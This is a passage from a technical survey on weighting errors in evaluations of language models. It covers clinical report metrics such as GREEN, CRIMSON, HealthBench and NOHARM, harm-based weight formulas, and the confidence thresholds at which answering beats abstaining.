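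Yu and colleagues also released ReXVal, a dataset used to test later measures. Six radiologists compared 200 generated reports, four for each of 50 cases, with the original reports. They counted errors of six types and marked each as clinically significant or insignificant. The types are a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the original report doesn't make, and a missing comparison.

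Ostmeier and colleagues trained a language model to label the same six types. If a report has $m$ findings that match the reference and $e$ significant errors, its score is

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{m}{m + e}$$

or 0 if nothing matches. An error is significant if it could change a clinical decision. GREEN therefore uses two weights: every significant error counts as 1 and every insignificant error as 0. A missed collapsed lung costs as much as a missed nodule that needs a follow-up scan in a few months.

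Ostmeier and colleagues tested whether this formula reflects what radiologists want by asking two radiologists which report they preferred in each pair, and kept the pairs on which they agreed. GREEN matched their preference 62% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 75%), compared with 57% (43% to 70%) for a plain sum of the errors. These intervals are too wide to show that either measure is better.

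### How CRIMSON scores a report

Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, replaced the two weights with four. A language model, GPT-5.2, first extracts the abnormal findings from both reports. It ignores normal findings, because radiologists differ in how many they mention and because a model could otherwise raise its score by listing healthy organs. It then gives each abnormal finding a weight, following guidelines that the researchers wrote with chest radiologists:

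| Class of finding | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | Tension pneumothorax, a life-threatening build-up of air around the lung |
| Actionable but not urgent | 0.5 | Nodule |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | Cervical rib, an extra rib at the base of the neck |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Age-related changes in the spine |

In CRIMSON, the weight depends on the patient's age and the reason for the scan. Calcium in the wall of the aorta gets a weight of 0 at age 75, when it is expected, but may get 0.5 at 25, when it is unusually early. Age and the reason for the scan are facts from outside the sentence, like those that mattered in Reiter's vomiting example.

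The model next compares the two lists. A finding can be missing from the generated report, false, or present in both reports with a detail wrong, such as its side, size or severity. Each wrong detail adds 0.5 to a penalty, but only if it could alter treatment. Under the guidelines, for example, a measurement must be off by more than 2 mm to count for a nodule smaller than 6 mm, and by more than 4 mm for a larger nodule.

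A matched finding with weight $w_i$ and detail penalty $a_i$ earns partial credit. The total credit is

$$C = \sum_i w_i \cdot \frac{w_i}{w_i + a_i}$$

One significant wrong detail leaves an urgent finding with two-thirds of its credit, an actionable one with half and a non-actionable one with a third. If $F$ is the total weight of the false findings and $W$ the total weight of the findings in the reference, the score is

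$$S = \frac{C - F}{W}$$

A perfect report scores 1. A report that describes a normal chest when the reference lists abnormalities scores 0, on the reasoning that a radiologist could have started from a normal template. If false findings ($F$) outweigh the credit ($C$), the score becomes $-A/(1+A)$, where $A = F - C$, so it approaches −1 but never reaches it.

Suppose the reference contains three findings with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so that $W = 1.75$. Five reports would score as follows:

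| Generated report | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All three findings, but the urgent one on the wrong side | $(0.67 + 0.5 + 0.25)/1.75$ | 0.81 |
| Misses the least important finding and adds a false one of weight 0.25 | $(1.5 - 0.25)/1.75$ | 0.71 |
| Misses only the urgent finding | $0.75/1.75$ | 0.43 |
| Describes a normal chest | $0/1.75$ | 0 |
| Misses all three and adds a false urgent finding | $-1/(1+1)$ | −0.5 |

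The second report scores much higher than the third, even though it has two errors and the third has only one. GREEN could rank them either way. It gives the third report, which misses the urgent finding, a score of $2/3 \approx 0.67$. It gives the second report, which has two small errors, $2/4 = 0.5$ if it labels both errors as significant and 1 if it labels neither as significant.

The four weights are still close together, which makes CRIMSON compensatory. Correctly positioned support devices, such as tubes and lines, count as non-actionable findings. For an intensive-care patient with a tension pneumothorax and five such devices, $W = 2.25$. A report that misses only the pneumothorax scores $1.25/2.25 \approx 0.56$, while one that misses only the five devices scores $1/2.25 \approx 0.44$. Baharoon and colleagues write that missing a life-threatening abnormality should dominate the evaluation,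 but with these weights, missing the five devices lowers the score more.

The ratios shrink further when the reference is normal. A correct normal report scores 1. Adding a false cervical rib lowers the score to $-0.25/1.25 = -0.2$, and adding a false tension pneumothorax lowers it to $-0.5$. These are drops of 1.2 and 1.5 points, so the penalty for the urgent error is only 1.25 times as large, although its weight is four times as large.

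### What the validation can confirm

Baharoon and colleagues tested CRIMSON on the 50 ReXVal cases. For each automatic measure, they calculated the Kendall correlation (how closely two rankings agree) with the number of significant errors the radiologists found. Yu and colleagues had selected four generated reports for each case using four different similarity measures, so there are four results. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

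| Reports selected with | GREEN's error count | CRIMSON's error count | CRIMSON's weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert | 0.71 (0.59–0.81) | 0.73 (0.61–0.83) | 0.78 (0.67–0.86) |
| BERTScore | 0.75 (0.63–0.85) | 0.72 (0.62–0.80) | 0.80 (0.71–0.87) |
| RadGraph | 0.71 (0.59–0.81) | 0.73 (0.61–0.83) | 0.77 (0.67–0.85) |
| BLEU | 0.80 (0.71–0.88) | 0.74 (0.61–0.84) | 0.78 (0.69–0.86) |

Weighting CRIMSON's errors raised the correlation in all four sets, by 0.04 to 0.08. The intervals overlap heavily, but because all the measures scored the same cases, a paired test might have detected a difference that separate intervals do not show. In the last set, GREEN's unweighted count did slightly better than CRIMSON's weighted total.

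Even a clear improvement could not confirm the ratios between the weights, because the target is an unweighted count of significant errors. If one report misses a tension pneumothorax and another misses two nodules, the radiologists count one significant error in the first and two in the second, while CRIMSON's weighted total is 1 for both. Weights that perfectly reflected harm would therefore disagree with the target in such cases. The improvement probably comes from the weights of 0 and 0.25, which reduce the influence of errors that radiologists consider insignificant, so weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0 might have done just as well.

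The radiologists' labels used as the target are also less reliable than they look. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReEvalMed*, calculated how closely pairs of ReXVal radiologists agreed on the number of errors of each type. The average correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 for significant errors and from −0.06 to 0.32 for insignificant ones. Many of these errors are rare, which tends to lower correlations, but weighting errors by type and significance requires these labels.

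RadCliQ's correlation with error counts varies widely with the set-up. Ostmeier and colleagues found a Kendall correlation of 0.61 between RadCliQ and the total number of errors across all 200 reports. Baharoon and colleagues, who looked at significant errors in one set of 50 reports at a time, found correlations between 0.12 and 0.35.

Baharoon and colleagues also built two tests. One of them, RadJudge, has 30 cases in which three chest radiologists agreed on how to rank two or more reports. CRIMSON ranked all 30 correctly, GREEN ranked 10, and no other measure ranked more than 8. But RadJudge's ten categories include patient context, normal findings, partial credit and weighting by significance, all of which the researchers had designed CRIMSON to handle. GREEN failed all three cases on patient context, which its formula cannot use. And because RadJudge tests only the order of reports,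 many other sets of weights would pass most of it.

RadPref may be more informative about the ratios between CRIMSON's weights. Three radiologists rated two generated reports for each of 100 cases on a scale from 1, completely wrong or dangerous, to 5, equivalent to the reference. The difference between CRIMSON's scores for the two reports matched the difference in ratings better than any other measure tested. But those measures differ from CRIMSON in much more than their weights. A better test would keep CRIMSON's list of errors and vary only the weights.

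In RadPref, when GPT-5.2 and a radiologist both found an error, they assigned it the same significance class 75% to 82% of the time, depending on the radiologist. Most disagreements were between neighbouring classes, but even a one-class difference changes the error's weight by a factor of two or reduces it to zero.

### Grave errors that automatic measures miss

Sensible weights are of little use if a measure can't tell a dangerous error from a harmless one. Li and colleagues had a language model alter one aspect of a radiology report at a time, producing 400 pairs of texts that clinicians then checked. Half the pairs had a change that could affect care, such as a 3 cm mass becoming an 8 cm mass, and half had one that couldn't, such as a breathing tube's distance from the point where the windpipe divides changing from 1 cm to 0.9 cm. A good measure should score the first group low and the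 second group high.

| Measure (0 to 100) | Significant errors | Insignificant errors |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| RaTEScore | 89.2 | 76.4 |
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 |

GREEN gave dangerous and harmless errors almost the same average score, and the other three measures scored the dangerous errors higher. BLEU measures shared wording, so it penalizes a harmless paraphrase heavily and a changed digit very little.

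However, the design of the test exaggerates the problem. Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding text in the pairs with significant errors, but often cut it from the other pairs. GREEN gives a report with three correct findings and one significant error a score of $3/4 = 0.75$, but it gives a text with a single finding 0 if it fails to match that finding, however trivial the difference. Some of GREEN's low scores for harmless errors may reflect short texts.

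The same difficulty affects a second test, in which Li and colleagues made five increasingly bad versions of each of four reports. Every measure's score rose between the version with trivial factual errors and the version with one significant error, and again between the version with several significant errors and the version that contradicted itself. In both cases, the worse version changed less of the text. These measures therefore respond partly to how much text has changed, but four reports are too few to show how often this would mislead an evaluator in practice.

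### Medical advice without a reference

A radiology report has an original to check against. An answer to a patient's question usually doesn't, and Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, avoids the problem by scoring how risky a response would be to act on, whether or not it is correct. A program searches each response for phrases in six categories: instructions about treatment, warnings against a drug or action, doses, advice about urgency, high-risk medicines such as insulin, and overconfident assertions. If $w_p$ is the weight of phrase $p$, $n(p,x)$ is 1 when the phrase appears in response $x$, and $|x|$ is the length of the response in tokens (words or parts of words), the score is

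$$\text{RSHS}(x) = \frac{\sum_p w_p\, n(p,x)}{1 + \log(1 + |x|)}$$

Doshi set the weights by hand to reflect the order of severity. For example, discouraging a patient from seeking care gets a higher weight than a general mention of urgency. Dividing by the logarithm of the length corrects only weakly for long answers. With natural logarithms, the denominator is 5.6 for a response of 100 tokens and 3.4 for one of 10 tokens.

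Doshi gave 200 made-up patient questions to three sizes of FLAN-T5, an older family of small models. The share of responses with at least one phrase from a category varied widely:

| Model | Treatment instructions | Warnings against a drug or action | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-small | 13.5% | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| FLAN-T5-base | 2.5% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| FLAN-T5-large | 31.0% | 3.0% | 33.5% |

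Doshi takes this as evidence that the models have different risk profiles, but the largest model may just give better advice. One question comes from a patient who has had chest tightness and shortness of breath for hours and asks whether to wait at home. Telling this patient to go to an emergency room is right, yet it raises the score. An empty answer scores 0, the best possible result. The score can help someone find responses that deserve a closer look, as Doshi intends, but it doesn't measure the harm done by hallucinations.

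### Omissions in clinical notes

In the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues checked, omissions outnumbered hallucinations by about nine to one, but doctors graded a much smaller share of the omissions as major. Weighting errors by severity therefore narrows the gap. If a major error has a weight of 10 and a minor one a weight of 1, omissions account for 4.5 times as much of the penalty as hallucinations. If only major errors count, omissions account for 3.4 times as much.

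Major hallucinations and major omissions are about equally common per sentence. The 84 major hallucinations amount to 0.65% of the sentences in the notes, and the 286 major omissions to 0.58% of the sentences in the transcripts. Someone deciding whether to use the notes should probably care more about errors per note. The notes average 0.64 major omissions and 0.19 major hallucinations each.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies in which only one analysed the risk to patients. Hallucination rates in this literature range from 1.47% (Asgari and colleagues) to 61.6%. Without severity grades, it is hard to tell how much this variation matters for patients.

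### Points set by physicians

Doctors set the weights in OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop the benchmark, which contains 5,000 health conversations. Each conversation has its own criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward something the response should contain, and negative points penalize misinformation or harmful suggestions. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), a grader adds up the points for all the criteria that the response meets, then divides by the total of the positive points.

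Suppose the criteria for the paracetamol question are stating the correct maximum dose (+10), warning about liver damage (+5), advising a doctor's visit if pain continues (+5), and stating a dose above the maximum (−10). A response that meets every positive criterion except the dose scores $10/20 = 0.5$. If it also states a dose above the maximum, it loses ten points and scores 0. The denominator is fixed in advance, so padding the response doesn't reduce the penalty.

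The method catches only errors that the list's criteria cover. Without a criterion for excessive doses, the response with 8 grams would score 0.5, the same as the response that left the dose out. An invented drug interaction would not lower the score unless a criterion covered it.

The average score also depends on when the evaluator cuts off negative scores. In the calculation that *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* describes, each negative response score is raised to 0 before averaging, so a disastrous answer counts the same as a useless one. If one response scores 0.9 and another −0.5, the average is 0.45. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that a successor, HealthBench Professional, limits only the final average, which would be 0.2 here. *InclusionMed* also reports results for PhysicianBench, where a model must pass every checkpoint in a case to get any credit.

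How the physicians chose their points is less clear. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for assigning one criterion more points than another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) points out that when OpenAI compared its automatic grader with physicians, the physicians judged only whether a response met each criterion, not whether the criterion deserved 10 points or 5. In most cases, only two physicians made these judgements.

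In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026), a language model assigns the points instead, on the same scale from −10 to 10, according to tiers of clinical severity. This makes the reasoning more uniform, but it doesn't show that the tiers have the right values.

The choice of points matters less when the weights are similar. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) gives numerical accuracy and medical safety 1.25 times the weight of five other qualities. Using equal weights instead changed the difference between the systems from 0.103 to 0.109 on a two-point scale, but the original weights were so similar that there was little room for a larger change. The researchers guard against grave errors by recording critical failures separately, rather than through the weights.

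### Severe harm from missing advice

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, a benchmark they have since updated, give every possible recommendation a rating for harm. They started with 100 cases based on real questions that primary-care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. For these they listed 4,249 things a doctor might do, such as ordering a particular test or starting an antibiotic. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9:

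| Rating | Meaning | Severity of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | The response should recommend it | Severe, moderate or mild harm if omitted |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The response should not recommend it | Mild, moderate or severe harm if included |

An action counts as severe only if all three physicians agree, and otherwise drops to a lower tier. This prevents one harsh rater from making an action count as severe, but it also places some severe errors in a lower tier. If each physician recognizes a severe action 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three will recognize it only about half the time.

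Mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Precision is the weighted share of appropriate recommendations among the model's recommendations that match an action on the list. Recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the model recommends. The main score, F1, combines the two as F1 at K does.

The severity tiers come from World Health Organization definitions, but Wu and colleagues chose the weights by trying many combinations and keeping the lowest weights at which small changes barely affected the ranking of models. Major translation errors were given a weight of 5 for much the same reason. Under Wu and colleagues' weights, a severe harm counts three times as much as a moderate one and 24 times as much as a mild one, but nobody established that it is that much worse.

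In Wu and colleagues' updated results, individual models made errors with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of these errors. Asgari and colleagues found a fairly similar share, 77% of major errors, in clinical notes, a different task. Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical response that recommends nothing. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model, but would have been scored as perfectly safe if only false or dangerous statements counted as errors.

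The share due to omissions partly reflects how the benchmark works. Its automatic grader often counts an action as omitted if the response implies it without stating it. Many omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a doctor who asked a narrow question might not expect in the answer. The benchmark also counts a harmful recommendation only if it matches a listed action, whereas every missing action is on the list by definition. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the first two points and describe the harm as what could happen if a clinician followed the response as a complete plan.

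### The price of an omission and the price of an invention

These measures seldom assign explicit relative weights to omissions and fabrications, but their formulas imply them. Suppose a complete response contains four equally serious items. One response omits an item but is otherwise perfect, while another includes all four and adds an equally serious false item.

| Measure | One item missing | One false item added |
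|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| CRIMSON | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| HealthBench, if all five criteria have the same number of points | 0.75 | 0.75, or 1 if no criterion covers the error |
| NOHARM's F1 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

GREEN and NOHARM penalize the omission slightly more than the invention, because both add an error but an omission also removes a correct item. CRIMSON penalizes the two equally here, although false findings can lower its score below 0 and omissions alone cannot. Doshi's score does not penalize omissions at all.

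A response can also get an item wrong, and the measures differ on whether this scores better or worse than omitting it. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives full points for a criterion that a response meets and none for an omission, and for most types of criteria it deducts half the criterion's points for an error. With four equally weighted criteria, an omission reduces the score from 100 to 75, and such an error reduces it to 62.5. CRIMSON gives two-thirds credit for a pneumothorax reported on the wrong side, and it never scores a matched finding below a missing one, however many details are wrong.

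Baharoon and colleagues defend partial credit by arguing that the report still directs a radiologist to the abnormality. That is reasonable if a radiologist looks at the image before anyone acts. If a doctor treats the patient from the report alone, naming the wrong side could be more dangerous than omitting the abnormality. A weight chosen for one setting could therefore reward the wrong behaviour in the other.

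Human review can also be a reason to penalise omissions more heavily, because a reader can check a false statement against the record, but an omission leaves nothing on the page to check. Wu and colleagues similarly observe that an incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one to someone who trusts it.

Some evaluators avoid setting a price. *IatroBench* (2026) reports the average harm from omissions and from harmful content separately. GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for harmful content, while Mistral Large scored 0.86 and 0.61. If a point of harm from content counts $k$ times as much as a point from omissions, the two models tie when

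$$1.13 + 0.09k = 0.86 + 0.61k, \quad \text{or} \quad k \approx 0.52$$

GPT-5.2 does less harm overall at any higher value of $k$, including equal weights. Mistral Large is the better choice for a reader who considers omissions more than about twice as bad.

The weight an evaluator gives an error affects the score only if the grader finds the error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, argues that language models are poor at noticing what a text leaves out, which in effect lowers the weight of omissions. The strict grader in NOHARM, by contrast, makes omissions count for more.

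Judges can also give the wrong weight to an omission that they do find. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a clinician regraded 20 facts that two language models had classed as critical, supporting or peripheral. Of the seven that the models had classed as critical, the clinician kept three in that class and moved four down to supporting. The sample is small, but under a scheme like NOHARM's, where a critical fact would count three times as much as a supporting one, the models' classes would have tripled the weight of those four facts relative to the clinician's.

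## How can weights be derived from the harm that errors cause?

Even the weights in clinical measures don't come from estimates of harm. To derive weights that do, an evaluator has to work out what happens once an error reaches a reader. Either the reader relies on it and it does damage, or someone catches it, which costs time. Let $r_i$ be the probability that a reader relies on an error of type $i$, $D_i$ the damage in that case, and $k_i$ the cost of catching the error otherwise. The expected harm of one such error, and therefore its weight, is

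$$w_i = r_i D_i + (1 - r_i)\,k_i$$

The formula doesn't include how often a model makes the error, because the weighted sum already multiplies each weight by the number of errors of that type. The damage from an error and the burden of catching it must be measured in the same unit, such as money, days of lost health, or multiples of the damage from a trivial error.

The numbers in the following example are invented, and they leave out the cost of catching errors:

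| Error | Chance that a reader relies on it | Damage | Weight | Relative to a wrong date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 37.5 |
| Invented citation | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Wrong date | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

Readers rely on the wrong date most often, because hardly anyone checks it, but it gets the lowest weight because so little follows from it. The other two weights depend heavily on how easily readers notice the error:

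| Change to the example | Dose : citation : date |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5 : 7.5 : 1 |
| Prescribing software stops nine in ten of the wrong doses that readers would have relied on | 3.75 : 7.5 : 1 |
| Readers rely on 90% of invented citations | 37.5 : 22.5 : 1 |
| A reference checker reduces reliance on invented citations to 3% | 37.5 : 0.75 : 1 |

In the second row, a wrong dose counts half as much as an invented citation, although it causes more harm whenever it goes undetected. In the last row, an invented citation counts for less than a wrong date.

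Even an error that everyone catches wastes the time of the person who catches it, and this lost time sets a minimum for the error's weight. Suppose the lost time counts as 1 point of harm for a wrong dose, 4 for an invented citation and 0.5 for a wrong date. The original weights become 30.4, 8.8 and 0.9, which changes the ratios only a little. But if readers rely on just 3% of invented citations, the weight of a citation is $0.6 + 3.88 \approx 4.5$, five times that of a wrong date.

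The same formula works for omissions. A reader relies on an omission by acting as if the missing information didn't exist, and catches it by noticing the gap.

### One weight for many different claims

A single weight for all wrong doses is an average over errors that have little in common. Suppose that nine out of ten wrong doses are slightly off, with a damage of 10 and a 65% chance that a reader relies on them. The tenth is ten times too high and would do 410 points of damage, but it looks so odd that readers rely on it only 15% of the time. The average damage is 50 and the average reliance 0.6, as in the first example. But the expected harm is 6.5 for a small error and 61.5 for a large one, and the average of these is

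$$\frac{9 \times 6.5 + 61.5}{10} = 12$$

This is well below the 30 that comes from multiplying the two averages. The general relation is

$$\overline{rD} = \bar{r}\,\bar{D} + \text{cov}(r, D)$$

where the last term, the covariance, is negative if readers tend to catch the most damaging errors. If the most damaging errors are also the most plausible, it is positive, and the product of the averages is too low. An evaluator who takes reliance from one study and damage from another will therefore get the wrong weight unless the two are unrelated within the type.

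Even a weight equal to the correct average harm can misrank models. If model A states ten doses that are slightly wrong and model B states two that are ten times too high, a weight of 12 per error gives A a penalty of 120 and B a penalty of 24, although the expected harm is 65 for A and 123 for B.

Weighting each claim avoids this, and it is the better choice when errors of one type vary greatly in harm and the models being compared make mild and severe ones in different proportions. But someone must judge the consequences of every error, and those judgements are noisy. Type weights are safer when graders disagree about individual claims, or when the models are so alike that these proportions are probably the same. A useful compromise is to split a type at the point where harm changes most. In this example, a separate type for doses more than twice the correct amount would capture nearly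 all of the difference.

### When is a wrong answer worse than no answer?

Weights can also tell a model when to abstain. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score is $p - c(1 - p)$, which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays if confidence exceeds |
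|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 30 | 97% |

Dividing the harm weight of a wrong answer, meaning its expected harm, by the benefit of a correct one gives $c$. If a correct dose is worth 10 points to the user and a wrong one does 30 points of harm, then $c = 3$ and the model should be at least 75% sure before answering. If a correct citation is worth 2 points and an invented one does 6 points of harm, the threshold is again 75%. A wrong dose does five times as much harm as an invented citation, but the threshold is the same because it depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit.

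*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., OpenAI, 2025) uses this relation in reverse. It proposes that each test question state a confidence target $t$ and that a wrong answer lose $t/(1-t)$ points, so that answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above $t$. A target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (The paper lists the penalty for a target of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Most popular benchmarks give both wrong answers and abstentions a score of zero, which corresponds to a target of 0 and makes guessing the best strategy.

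Kalai and his co-authors accept that penalties would ideally reflect real-world harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A stated target can be arbitrary and still allow fair grading, because the model is given the rules. They also acknowledge that sorting answers into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" ignores how large an error is.

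Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four models on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, using prompts that offered partial credit for abstaining. The credit levels were equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

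Stating the penalty in the prompt raised scores. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question when the prompt didn't mention the scoring and 0.18 when it did, while Claude Opus 4.5 went from 0.07 to 0.14. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), however, reports that leading models almost entirely ignore penalties stated in the prompt. Both findings are consistent with models responding far too weakly to the penalty for errors.

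Models also have trouble judging the stakes for themselves. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of prompt on four models and scored the results from 0 to 1, deducting more for errors with worse consequences. A simple hint about refusing raised Qwen3.7 Plus from 0.663 to 0.768, but an instruction to consider the risk of each question raised it only to 0.666. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the instruction about risk worked slightly better than the hint. A developer who has derived a penalty from harm should therefore probably state it in the prompt instead of relying on the model to infer it.

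Giving +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one sets $c = 1$ and the threshold at one half. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use this scoring for 6,000 factual questions in six fields, including law, health and the humanities. Their index is

$$\text{OI} = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}$$

Partially correct answers and abstentions both score zero. A wrong answer about a medicine receives the same penalty as one about literature, so the index applies a single threshold of 50% to fields with very different stakes. Kalai and colleagues make the same objection to such scores, arguing that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity.

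Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, and a model that always abstained would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. These are results from November 2025 and newer models have since appeared, but they show how much depends on the penalty. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published accuracy and hallucination rates:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score if $c = 1$ | Score if $c = 3$ |
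|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31.2% | 5 | −58 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 21.8% | −6 | −49 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49.4% | −10 | −109 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku answers fewer than half as many questions correctly as Claude 4.1 Opus, but it scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 2.1 points, equivalent to a confidence threshold of 68%. The prompt told the models only that abstaining was better than being wrong. If it had stated a penalty of 3, they might have answered fewer questions, so the last column probably overstates their losses.

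When an answer can go wrong in several ways, confidence alone doesn't settle whether to give it. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the answer contains an error of type $i$, with penalty $c_i$, and suppose it can contain only one. Answering pays when

$$p > \sum_i q_i c_i$$

Suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer, and the penalty is 0.5 for a harmless error and 30 for a dangerous one. If the remaining 10% consists of 9% harmless and 1% dangerous errors, the expected penalty is 0.345 and the model should answer. If it consists of 5% harmless and 5% dangerous errors, the expected penalty is 1.525 and the model should abstain, even though it is just as likely to be right. If the model reports only its overall confidence, the user can't tell these cases apart. In a longer response, the model can apply the same test to each claim and leave out only the risky ones. For example, it can explain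 what a drug does and refer the reader to the leaflet for the dose.

All of this assumes that abstaining costs nothing, which is often false. Someone who gets no answer may have to call customer support or go without help, and in NOHARM, recommending nothing was potentially more harmful than any model's advice. Lei and colleagues therefore charge $C_R$ points for refusing a question that the model had enough information to answer. If a wrong answer costs $L$, answering then pays when

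$$p \ge \frac{L - C_R}{1 + L}$$

They set $C_R$ at 2, which lowers the threshold from 90% to 70% for an error with a penalty of 9. If the penalty is less than 2, the model should always answer. Their ranking of 20 models barely changed when $C_R$ was between 0.5 and 4, but changed substantially from 16 upward.

### Measuring how often readers rely on errors

The most direct way to estimate $r_i$ is to plant errors of known types in otherwise correct text, give it to people doing their normal work, and count how many errors remain. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with 20 primary-care physicians, who reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained an inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission. According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without any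 edits, and 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to address the errors adequately. Medical Economics, a trade publication, reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error.

If those figures apply to each error, between 65% and 75% of physicians missed each one. These similar rates suggest that differences in weight between the errors should come mostly from the harm they do. But 20 physicians are too few to establish that the rates are similar. If 14 of 20 miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 48% to 85%.

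An error that the physician misses causes harm only if the patient acts on it and nobody else intervenes. If the physician misses a wrong dose 70% of the time, 80% of patients would follow it, and the pharmacist lets half of those cases through, then $r = 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.28$. Biro and colleagues measured something similar to the first of these numbers, but not the other two.

Other settings give very different rates. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review, so about one in eight remained. A wrong dose with a damage of 50 would have a weight of about 6 at that rate and 35 at the rate in the patient-message simulation. The two studies differ in their texts, tasks and reviewers, so they don't show which caused the difference in rates.

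The review also reports a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, including the time spent catching errors. This is an upper limit for $k$ because it covers every edit, including changes of style. It also includes time spent checking claims that turn out to be true, which should not count towards the weight of any error type.

Readers may catch a type of error much more often if someone tells them to look for it. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), ten experts judged answers to research questions. Without guidance, between one and three of them mentioned any given type of hallucination, and one noticed false citation details only because a citation garbled the expert's own name. With a checklist of error types, five of the ten identified false citation details. The experiment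 didn't include a known number of planted false citations, so these figures aren't catch rates, but they suggest that a reliance of 0.3 for invented citations is too low for readers who have no checklist.

Warnings may have more limited effects on what people do. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), untrained readers rated genuine text and text with minor or major hallucinations. A warning about hallucinations led them to click "dislike" more often but hardly changed how often they clicked "like" or "share". If the damage spreads through sharing, an evaluator who estimated reliance from readers' ratings alone would overestimate the benefit of a warning.

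Records from real use are cheaper than experiments but harder to interpret. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports frequent corrections to names, medication doses and test details. Those corrections show which errors clinicians catch, but not what share of each type, because nobody counted the errors they missed. The same problem will affect *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a planned study in which physicians will log the errors they find under seven headings.

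A second reviewer can partly solve this. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors, another independently finds 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found half of the second reviewer's errors, so probably found about half of all errors, which puts the total at about 60. The method underestimates the total if both reviewers miss the same errors. *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, an ophthalmology study, describes errors that both might miss, such as advice based on an outdated protocol, or a six-month check-up for a glaucoma patient who should return after three months. Such advice looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the patient or the current protocol.

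Planting errors avoids the problem because the experimenter knows the total. An experiment needs about 42 independent readings of each error type to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a reliance of 60% from one of 30%, and nearly 390 to have the same chance of distinguishing 60% from 50%.

### Putting numbers on the damage

Medicine already has scales for harm. The best known for medication errors is the index of the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), which has nine categories. Category A covers circumstances that could lead to an error. In B, the error didn't reach the patient. In C and D, it reached the patient but did no harm, although in D the patient needed monitoring or treatment to make sure of that. E and F cover temporary harm, G permanent harm, H harm that required life-saving treatment, and I death.

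The index combines two quantities that are separate in the formula for expected harm. The split between B and the later categories shows how often someone caught the error in time, while the split among C to I shows how much damage it did otherwise. A hospital could estimate both from a complete record of its wrong doses, but staff are more likely to report an error that hurt someone than one that nobody noticed, so the reports will probably overstate the average damage.

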